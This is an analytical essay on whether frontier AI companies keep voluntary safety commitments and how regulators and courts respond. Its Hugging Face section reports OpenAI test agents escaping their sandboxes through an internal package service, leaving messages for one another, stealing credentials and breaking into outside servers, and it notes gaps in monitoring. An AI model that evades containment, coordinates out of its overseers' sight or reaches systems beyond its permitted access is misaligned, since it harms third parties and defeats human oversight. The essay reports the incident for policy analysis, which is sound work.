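In 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" if safety work fell behind. It told the British government in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that this was perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

The promise had an exception from the start, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, traces how it grew. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency," such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

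On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic moved some of its former commitments to the industry list, including security strong enough to stop theft by hostile states, and said it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It kept its existing ASL-3 protections.

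Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay apply when delay would put it at relatively little commercial disadvantage. The first applies if Anthropic has a clear lead, when a delay doesn't hand customers to a rival, and it ends if Anthropic loses that lead. The second applies if every close competitor has strong safety measures, and so has also taken on the expense of precautions. Delay would hurt Anthropic's business most in a close race against a rival without such measures, and Anthropic now makes no promise to stop in that situation. Both promises also apply only to models that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams.

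Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened its case for asking others to act. Federal politics had turned toward competitiveness and away from safety. And some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible." Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME, as quoted by Futurism, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

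Whether Anthropic broke its promise depends on what the promise was. The policy always allowed revisions with board approval, and Anthropic published this one with its reasons. But according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. Williams and Freund found that many people had read the pause as binding and that Anthropic had not corrected them.

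The promise fails the cost test on either view. Anthropic had never had to pause, and it rewrote the policy because of a cost it expected, "before we reach these higher levels," in its own words. Drizzle could have escaped a pledge to follow the app code in the same way, by changing the pledge before the cost arrived.

The best defense of the change is that the alternatives were worse. Williams and Freund compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which it believed would leave less careful developers in front. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its own models added little risk. Or it could have dropped the promise and explained why. Williams and Freund preferred the last option because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment the company wouldn't follow. They had started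 with a rather negative view of the change, and they still worried that other companies would copy the retreat without the added transparency.

Accepting this defense means conceding a lot. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely, and if they were right, the promise would not have changed what Anthropic did in the situation it was written for. The promise may still have helped earlier by giving staff a reason to finish the ASL-3 safeguards on time.

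A company also has a reason not to admit that it has reached a threshold if reaching it would have burdensome consequences. On February 10, two weeks before it rewrote its policy, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but that it was becoming hard to rule out this ability with confidence. Crossing that threshold would have obliged Anthropic to publish a case that it had reduced the risk of models pursuing their own harmful goals to an acceptable level. The new policy dropped both the threshold and the obligation. Yet while Anthropic was preparing to loosen its policy, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 that the existing policy did not require.

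Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with a public list of safety goals and a promise to report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The goals are not "hard commitments," but Anthropic says it will grade its progress, and by April it had met two. Outsiders can check whether a report appears on time, but they could never check whether Anthropic was keeping a promise to pause at an uncertain threshold.

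Later versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* restored some of the old language about pausing, but not the obligation to pause. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it chose. By July, the policy stated that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. Every company is free to pause, so these sentences express an intention but don't constrain Anthropic.

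### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI put its exception in the main text of its framework, in the April 2025 clause on competitors. OpenAI said that if it relaxed its requirements under that clause, it would "still keep safeguards at a level more protective." This should stop it from copying a careless rival, although OpenAI would judge for itself what counts as more protective.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of another change in the same update, under which OpenAI would only consider testing whether its models could spread disinformation. Those tests had been mandatory. The update shows what OpenAI was willing to promise, but the clause provides evidence for the cost test only when OpenAI has to decide whether to use it. OpenAI would have to announce that decision, so outsiders would know about it.

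Google dropped an older promise for a similar reason. After employees protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a military contract, the company announced that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* reports that Google removed that commitment in early 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. A $1.2 billion contract with Israel in 2021 had already suggested that Google was moving back toward national security work.

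Wildeford allowed that the change might have been justified, and if so, the flexibility of voluntary promises was useful. But that flexibility helps the public only if companies use it when the facts about safety change. Google and Anthropic both cited competitors, whose behavior affects how much a company gives up by keeping a promise at least as much as it affects whether the promise is still a good idea.

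### Safety reports that came after the launch

Some lapses involve promises that were easy to keep. In 2023, Google promised the White House that it would report publicly on its models. In spring 2025, it released its flagship model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but published no safety report for weeks. The first version of the report, published in April, was light on detail, according to Lovely. xAI had a similar lapse when it released Grok 4 without an evaluation report.

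Reporting on tests that a company has already run is a small burden compared with delaying a product. If the tests were complete, Google could have kept its promise by having staff write faster or by briefly delaying the launch. It launched before publishing the report, so the promise did poorly on the cost test even though the burden was small. In Google's defense, the commitment set no deadline and the company did publish, but users and outside researchers need the report most in the weeks when a model is new.

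The same pressure can affect the tests themselves. Lovely cited an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. Better tools may explain part of the change, but a framework that requires tests without specifying how long they should take gives no way to tell whether testing was faster because of better tools or because it was rushed.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

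The most serious test of these commitments came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden answer. The set included 198 tasks that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved.

The models ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access. They could install software only through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted internally. The agents turned Artifactory into a message board, used it to reach the internet and went looking for answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) together give this sequence:

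| Date | Event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents | None recorded |
| Late May | An internal team sees the message board in use and agents reaching the internet | The leaders who later handled the July 5 incident don't learn what it means |
| June 27 | A security tool flags suspicious activity | On-call staff decide that the evaluation need not stop |
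| July 4–5 | Agents overload Artifactory and it fails | Security staff remove exposed credentials and rebuild it; evaluations resume |
| July 8 | Agents rebuild the message board and regain internet access | None recorded |
| July 10–13 | Agents find leaked passwords and break into Hugging Face | None recorded |
| July 19 | Another alert; agents have also gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI begins stopping the evaluation |

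The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets. This gained them nothing on the test. Many already had the answers they needed but kept going because they wrongly believed the grader also checked how they had found the answers.

#### Which promises applied

OpenAI had promised to test its models for dangerous abilities, and the break-in happened during such a test. The company had switched off the safeguards that stop released models from hacking. OpenAI (2026) says it did this to measure the models' maximum ability. That is a sound reason, since testers learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try, but a test without those safeguards needs stronger containment.

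None of OpenAI's promises clearly specified those walls. The model chiefly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The main framework required safeguards for such a model only if it reached the Critical level, and OpenAI has not said that this one did. A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, comes closer, because its definition of loss of control includes a model "evading the controls of a model developer." The incident was therefore a failure to manage a risk that OpenAI had already identified in writing, but it did not clearly break a promise.

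#### Whether OpenAI set warnings aside

The June 27 alert is the most troubling event in the sequence because staff looked at the activity and let the evaluation continue. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response."

The record doesn't show that anyone knowingly chose speed over safety. According to OpenAI, the people who saw the message board in May and the people who dealt with the outage in July had different information. OpenAI also didn't monitor models' reasoning in every run where they used tools, and The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that the company admitted nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. This looks more like poor coordination than a deliberate trade-off. But researchers lose time when they stop an evaluation, and a company under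 less pressure might have stopped first and investigated afterwards.

OpenAI let outsiders check part of its account. Three employees of safety organizations, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days in total at its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. The investigators studied what the models did, so OpenAI's own report remains the main source on its managers' decisions.

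#### What OpenAI gave up afterwards

OpenAI's response was expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, announced that it had:

- paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release;
- put its largest planned training run of this kind on hold;
- required monitoring that adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers;
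- kept many research jobs suspended until they met new security rules.

OpenAI was also delaying the release of Astra, its next major model, Axios reported that month. The company had concluded on August 7 that Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking.

One new rule addresses the mistake of June 27, when staff let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it. When the monitoring system raises its highest alert, staff now have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule is more specific than anything in the 2026 accord, but it is an internal procedure that OpenAI can change.

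In August, OpenAI held back Astra, consistent with its framework's rule on Critical models, and gave up weeks of training while rivals kept working. It didn't use its clause on competitors, even though it expected other developers' models to reach similar abilities soon. It is less clear that the framework caused the pause. OpenAI described its new approach as one that "extends beyond" the framework, and it had just suffered a public disaster that had drawn in state attorneys general, so it might have paused even without a framework.

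A better test would be a model that reaches the Critical level when there has been no recent accident and a rival is about to launch. OpenAI's promised revision of its framework will affect that test. If the revision includes the 30-minute rule and states when training must stop, OpenAI will have turned an emergency measure into a commitment. In its August 26 statement, OpenAI mentions only "pacing capabilities when needed," which leaves the company to decide when that is.

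In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause without having paused. OpenAI had not clearly promised to pause, but it did so in July and August. The break-in did more to slow OpenAI than its written commitments had. In these two cases, the wording of the commitments did not reliably predict what the companies did.

### Whether employees can press for compliance

Employees can notice broken promises that outsiders can't see, but noticing them isn't enough. In May, about six weeks before the break-in, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents breaking the rules, but the information didn't reach the people who needed it in a form they could use.

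Anthropic has the more detailed published procedure. Employees can report suspected violations anonymously and have a choice of recipients. The company promises to investigate promptly, protect employees who report from retaliation and update the board every quarter. It also promises not to use contracts that stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. These terms address real obstacles to reporting, but Anthropic handles the cases internally, so the procedure's existence is only weak evidence that it works.

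Employees also need information before they can object. In February 2026, Anthropic promised to share complete risk reports with all staff who hold regular clearance. In July, it narrowed the promise to at least 200 employees, with a lightly redacted version for the rest, because the company was growing and some of the material was highly sensitive. Two hundred readers are still a meaningful check, but the company now has more say over who reads the complete reports.

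Protests by Google employees won the company's 2018 pledge on weapons and surveillance. Google later dismissed employees who protested against its contract with Israel, according to Wildeford. It then withdrew the pledge. Employees did not have enough influence to make the pledge last, perhaps because Google had come to value the contracts more or fear the protests less.

### Why the visible cases are a biased sample

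We can't estimate from these cases how often companies keep promises that work against their interests, because outsiders learn about some kinds of case far more often than others.

| What outsiders learn about | Kept promises they see | Broken promises they see | Apparent failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the breaches, a tenth of the kept promises | 9 | 5 | 36% |
| A tenth of the breaches, half of the kept promises | 45 | 1 | 2% |

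The true failure rate is 10 percent in both rows. In practice, the observed rate can be higher or lower than the true one. A missing safety report is obvious, while a company's quiet decision not to train a model leaves no trace. But companies also advertise their restraint, as Anthropic did with Opus 4, and a breach that stays inside the company may never become public. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, five days before OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. If the agents had attacked only OpenAI's own systems, the public might have learned much less.

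Failures to keep specific promises are also easier to see than failures to keep vague ones. Anthropic appears so often in this section partly because it wrote detailed commitments and records every change to them. Mistral published no framework, so it had no commitments in one to weaken, but that should not be counted as a better record.

The most important missing cases are those in which a company decided that a model had not reached a threshold. If staff resolve a doubtful test result in favor of a launch, the commitment never takes effect and outsiders see a normal release. In May 2025, Anthropic resolved its doubt in favor of applying extra safeguards, but the burden of those safeguards was manageable. To learn what companies do when the burden is too great, researchers would need the test results and internal deliberations for models that companies judged to be just below a threshold.

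## What agencies and courts did about broken promises

An agency with subpoena power can demand the internal records that outside researchers lack, and a court can order a company to pay for breaking a promise. No agency or court seems to have done either over the NTIA's privacy texts.

There is no widely known FTC case over the app code, the drone practices or the face recognition recommendations. This statement is based on the agency's prominent privacy cases rather than a search of all its complaints, and even a full search would miss inquiries that the FTC closed without making them public. Finding no cases would still be weak evidence that companies complied, because the FTC had almost nothing to enforce. At most two app companies announced notices based on the app code, and the other two texts contained little that a company could clearly break.

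The agency did use its deception authority against other broken privacy promises in those years, and two of the cases show what it needed to win.

### Google's false statement to Safari users

Ad networks use small files called cookies to recognize a browser. Apple's Safari browser blocked most outside advertisers' cookies by default. Google told Safari users that they didn't need to do anything to avoid targeted ads from DoubleClick, its ad network, because this default setting "effectively accomplishes the same thing" as opting out.

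Google then got around the setting. Safari made an exception for sites where the user had submitted a form, so Google used code that made it look to Safari as if the user was submitting one (FTC, 2012). Once Safari had accepted one DoubleClick cookie, it accepted all other DoubleClick cookies. Anyone could inspect the code that reached users' browsers, and Jonathan Mayer, a researcher at Stanford, published a description of the method in February 2012.

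Google had also said that it belonged to the Network Advertising Initiative, whose members must follow an industry code on disclosing how they collect and use data. The FTC counted that statement among the promises Google had made to users. The White House relied on the same reasoning when it proposed its privacy codes that year.

But the fine depended on an earlier case. EPIC's *FTC Fines Google $22.5 Million for Privacy Violations* (2012) reports that Google had settled with the FTC in 2011 over Buzz, a social network, and had agreed not to misrepresent how it protected personal information. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It gets an order against repeating the conduct, and can seek fines if the company violates the order. So a company that broke a pledge to follow the app code would probably have received only an order for the first violation.

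A federal court approved Google's $22.5 million penalty on November 16, 2012, and the FTC called it record-setting. Google took in about $38 billion in 2011, or $22.5 million roughly every five hours. Later fines were much larger. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating a 2012 order.

### TRUSTe's missed checks

TRUSTe, whose seal Edelman had found on a disproportionate number of untrustworthy websites, told the public that it rechecked every certified company each year. In November 2014, the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped the yearly check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. The agency also objected that TRUSTe had let clients keep calling it a nonprofit after it became a for-profit company in 2008.

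| | Google, 2012 | TRUSTe, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | Safari's default setting works like opting out of DoubleClick's tracking | Every certified company gets a yearly check |
| Proof | Code that made Safari treat a page visit as a form submission | More than 1,000 missing checks |
| Payment | $22.5 million, for violating an earlier order | $200,000, under a settlement |

Both statements were precise enough for the FTC to prove them false. The agency only had to decide whether TRUSTe's checks had taken place, not whether they were good. An auditor under the 2026 accord that advertises checks it doesn't carry out could face the same charge. If the auditor reports only to its client's board and advertises nothing, consumers have no statement to rely on.

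The FTC has already applied its authority to AI. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) cites the FTC's cases against DoNotPay and Air AI, both over unsubstantiated claims about what paying customers would get from AI products. A promise to contain a model during an internal experiment has less to do with anyone's purchase, so the FTC would find it harder to treat a breach as deception.

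BBB National Programs, a nonprofit that runs self-regulation programs, also points out that regulators and courts often refer to voluntary standards when judging whether a company acted reasonably. A voluntary standard could therefore affect a lawsuit even if nobody can enforce it directly. The drone negotiators had tried to prevent this with their disclaimer about the legal standard of care.

### What Illinois law did about face recognition

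The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, passed in 2008, covers the practice over which the face recognition talks broke down. A private company must tell people in writing that it is collecting a scan of their face geometry, explain why and for how long, and get their written release. People whose rights a company violates can sue it themselves for $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per reckless or intentional one, or for their actual losses if those are greater. In 2019, the state's supreme court ruled in a case against the theme park company Six Flags that people can sue without showing further harm.

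Glance, the imaginary company that identifies passers-by for nearby shops, could follow every recommendation in the NTIA's 2016 text and still be liable in Illinois. If it scanned 20,000 people there without their written release, it would owe $20 million if it was negligent or $100 million if it was reckless.

The largest settlements over face data under the law have been:

| Company | Practice at issue | Settlement |
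|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Suggesting names for faces in users' photos | $650 million (2021) |
| Google | Grouping photos by face in Google Photos | $100 million (2022) |
| TikTok | Collecting face data from videos, along with other privacy claims | $92 million (2022) |

Facebook users in Illinois had sued the company in April 2015, two months before industry refused both consent rules at the NTIA. The lawsuit may have been another reason for the refusal, because Facebook was about to argue in court that it had not needed written consent, and endorsing a consent rule in Washington could have embarrassed its lawyers. No record of the talks confirms that the lawsuit affected Facebook's position.

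In November 2021, months after a judge approved the settlement, Facebook announced that it would shut down its face recognition system and delete more than a billion face templates. The Illinois case was not the only pressure on the company, because the FTC's 2019 order also restricted how it could use the technology. Still, nothing in the NTIA's text would have led Facebook to give up a working product.

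The clearest result involved Clearview AI, which had copied billions of photographs from the internet and sold a service that identified strangers from a picture. In 2015, consumer groups had wanted to stop almost exactly this kind of company. The ACLU sued under the Illinois law, and in a 2022 settlement Clearview agreed to stop selling access to its face database to most private businesses nationwide. Police outside Illinois could still buy access. A separate settlement in 2025 gave the people in the photographs 23 percent of the company, a stake then worth about $52 million.

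Critics of the Illinois law also have good arguments. It lets people collect money without showing that a company harmed them, and employers have faced large claims over time clocks that scan fingerprints. The law probably also kept some harmless features from people. In 2018, Google withheld from users in Illinois and Texas a feature that matched selfies with museum portraits. Illinois legislators accepted part of the criticism in 2024, when they limited each person to one recovery for repeated scans by the same company.

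A comparison with Texas helps separate the effect of the consent rule from that of private lawsuits. Texas also required consent, but only its attorney general could sue. The office brought its first case in 2022, against Facebook's parent company Meta, which settled for $1.4 billion two years later. A public enforcer can therefore win more than private plaintiffs, but the law had little visible effect before that case.

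### How California turned frameworks into legal duties

California has gone furthest toward making frontier AI companies keep their own promises. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, on September 29, 2025, exactly a year before the accord. He had vetoed the state's first attempt, a different safety bill, in 2024, according to O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025).

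Most of the law took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each of them must:

- write a safety framework, publish it and follow it;
- explain in the framework how it sets capability thresholds, reduces risks, uses outside evaluators and protects model weights;
- publish a report when it releases a new frontier model;
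- tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger;
- avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about how well it follows its framework.

The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. Only the attorney general can seek penalties for breaking the framework rules. The maximum is $1 million per violation, as Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* also notes.

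SB 53 removes the biggest weakness of the NTIA's design, because a large developer can't avoid the duty by declining to adopt a framework. But each company still writes its own framework and can revise it at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore allows changes like the one Anthropic made in February 2026, when it replaced its promise to pause.

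Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model High for hacking. The group argued that, at this rating, OpenAI's framework called for extra safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

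OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model could also work by itself over long periods, and it conceded that the wording was ambiguous. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026) that the company was "confident in our compliance" with the law. Nolan reported that a violation could cost OpenAI millions of dollars. The state's justice department would not comment.

OpenAI's defense shows a problem with enforcing a text that the company wrote. If a court accepts any reasonable reading, a company benefits from writing its framework vaguely. A court might instead read unclear terms against the company that drafted them, as courts often do with contracts, but no court has settled this question under SB 53. The watchdog could complain but not sue, so the question won't reach a judge unless the attorney general brings a case.

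### New York's law and the European code

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and agreed with legislators on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Under the agreement, the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it could not have affected the events of 2026.

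The European Union's arrangement is closer to what the White House wanted in 2012. The AI Act sets general duties for companies that make general-purpose models, and the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, explains how to meet them. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models. Companies that sign and follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the law, an incentive that the NTIA talks lacked. Companies that refuse to sign must satisfy regulators some other way.

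About two dozen companies had signed by August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. Meta's refusal shows that a company may reject a code even when legislation backs it, though the law still covers Meta's models.

The AI Act's duties for these models began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, order changes and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had these enforcement powers for only four months, so it is too early to judge how it will use them.

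Companies can also challenge such laws in court. xAI sued to block a different California statute, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It argued that the statute takes trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment and compels speech in violation of the First. OpenAI and Anthropic posted their summaries and did not sue. Sokhansanj, in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, noted that companies could use xAI's arguments against other AI transparency laws. SB 53 is a possible target because it also compels publication, although it allows companies to redact trade secrets.

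### The FTC investigates Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC's investigation of AI developers became public one day after the companies signed the accord (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026). The investigation had begun that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), so it was not a response to the accord.

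On October 14, the FTC sent each company a civil subpoena of more than 50 pages. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the agency asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. These records suit a deception case because lawyers could compare what the companies told the public with what their staff knew. The FTC can also act against unfair practices without showing a broken promise, but it must show substantial harm that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh.

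On October 26, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It said people at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not name them, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors that day and had warned them that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models.

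These warnings are evidence on the consequence test, since the managers who write them have foreseen how enforcement could harm their companies. They don't show that any company broke a promise. The FTC has not publicly accused either company of a violation or named a commitment it thinks they broke.

Anthropic predicted in its share prospectus that the government would continue to scrutinize it disproportionately. If companies come to believe that enforcement depends on their relations with the administration, they will have less reason to think that keeping promises will protect them, and the investigation could be less useful as a check.

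*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation also covers METR, which helped examine the Hugging Face break-in. The FTC may only want METR's records. But outside evaluators are among the few people who can check a company's claims, and a small organization may do less of this work if it expects legal bills to follow.

### California's case against OpenAI

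In September 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and at the end of that month he served a subpoena on OpenAI (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on November 16.

The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office cites two older laws and not SB 53. The state's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law covers conduct that interferes with rights the whole community shares.

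The first claim depends partly on promises. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public with assurances that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure sandboxes. He also alleges that the company didn't follow its own internal policies and continued experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on a promise, because it is about the danger that the tests created for other people's computers.

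The state may have preferred these laws for two reasons. Neither of OpenAI's written frameworks clearly specified how to contain a research prototype during a test, so a charge that the company had broken its framework would have led to the same kind of argument over wording as in the Codex dispute. Deception law also covers blog posts and other public assurances. These reasons are inferred from the texts, since the state has not explained its choice.

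Bonta also accuses OpenAI of withholding information. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that the company answered subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts," other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If the count of 80 is right, the state has already learned through subpoena of more than 50 incidents that OpenAI had not disclosed voluntarily.

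OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out one company for a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports since the break-in, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated constructively with the attorney general, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. This is a fair point about the company's conduct since July, when it gave up weeks of training, but neither that conduct nor other labs' failures rebut the allegation that OpenAI's earlier assurances were false.

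Proving that OpenAI acted "knowingly," as Bonta alleges, may depend on internal messages. Duball cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that staff warnings about security went unheeded months before the break-in and that executives had called for faster testing. OpenAI's account instead suggests that different teams held different parts of the information. A court could compare the emails with that account, which outside researchers have been unable to do.

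The state is seeking orders to stop the alleged practices, the surrender of profits from them, and up to $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The total penalty depends mostly on how the court counts violations. If it treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the maximum would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). If it counted a million misleading messages to consumers against one defendant, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. A California appeals court accepted the second way of counting in 2022, when it upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over misleading statements about pelvic mesh implants.

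Other plaintiffs are testing related theories:

- Several states have sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users. The Florida Attorney General's Office, for example, alleges that the company falsely assured users that the product was safe.
- A class action over the Hugging Face break-in relies on California's computer crime law and argues that the agents' autonomy is no defense, as Duball reported.
- Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies on November 12. Their filing, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), relies on the same statute as the state's but seeks only an injunction. Private plaintiffs face an extra hurdle under that law because they must show that they lost money or property.

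No plaintiff in these suits is asking a court to enforce the 2026 accord or the 2023 White House commitments. The suits show that breaking into someone's computers or misleading customers can have consequences, as it could before the companies made these commitments.

### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A joint promise to publish safety reports is unlikely to violate the act, but a joint promise to delay new models is riskier because cartels also limit output, and customers who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses.

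On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Since a 2007 Supreme Court decision, plaintiffs have needed facts that suggest an actual agreement, and similar behavior alone is not enough. That is a difficulty here because several executives can hold the same opinion without having made an agreement. The companies also continued to release models, which makes a joint slowdown harder to prove.

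If plaintiffs did prove an agreement, the companies could not rely on safety alone to justify it. In 1978, a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress, not the engineers, had the authority to decide whether competition was good for the public.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their position makes sense for audits and sharing information about risks, where guidance could reassure cautious lawyers. Guidance would help less with an agreement to pause,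 since it doesn't stop customers from suing.

Antitrust law therefore discourages the joint promises that would most relieve competitive pressure. Each company can still decide on its own to pause, and companies can jointly ask Congress to require pauses, because antitrust law generally protects joint lobbying. But only a government can safely impose a limit that binds them all.

### One broken promise under three kinds of rules

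Suppose a large developer called Lantern publishes a framework that promises four weeks of testing by outside biologists before it releases any model above its biology threshold. A new model crosses the threshold. A rival is about to launch, so Lantern stops testing after one week, releases the model and announces, "We followed our safety framework in full."

| | Accord alone | FTC's deception authority | SB 53 |
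|---|---|---|---|
| What someone must show | Nothing that leads to a penalty | Lantern's announcement was false and likely to affect consumers' choices | Lantern did not follow its framework |
| Who can act | Its auditor and board committee | The FTC | California's attorney general |
| First consequence | A report to the board | Usually an order, without a fine | Up to $1 million per violation |
| If Lantern had made no announcement | No change | A weaker case, based on the framework itself | The broken framework is still a violation |

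Under the accord, the auditor might notice the shortened tests and tell the board committee, which is supposed to make the company fix problems. If the committee does nothing, outsiders may never find out, and the government has no penalty to impose.

The FTC could use Lantern's announcement, which is as clearly false as TRUSTe's claim about yearly checks. It would still have to persuade a court that customers cared about the missing three weeks. A business that bought the model for its own laboratory might well have cared, but someone who uses it to plan meals probably didn't. The case could be harder to win if only a few customers cared.

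California would not have to show that anyone relied on the promise. It could claim two violations, one for the missing tests and one for the false announcement, with a combined maximum penalty of $2 million. If waiting three more weeks would have cost Lantern $50 million in sales, the penalty would be 4 percent of what it gained by breaking its promise, so a company that considered only the fine would launch. Lantern also has to consider its reputation and the prospect of an investigation, but SB 53's penalties alone are too small to deter a company when keeping its promise is expensive.

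Under all three, it would have been legally safer for Lantern to change "four weeks" to "an appropriate period" before the launch, publish its reasons and release the model after one week. It would have broken no promise, deceived nobody and complied with SB 53's rule on revisions.

### The incentive to promise less

Stronger enforcement makes vague commitments more attractive. Lawyers for frontier AI companies now have more reason to repeat the warning about public pledges that law firms gave app developers. Each specific number or deadline in a framework could become evidence in a lawsuit. A framework that lets the company decide what is "appropriate" carries less risk, even if the company's tests are just as thorough.

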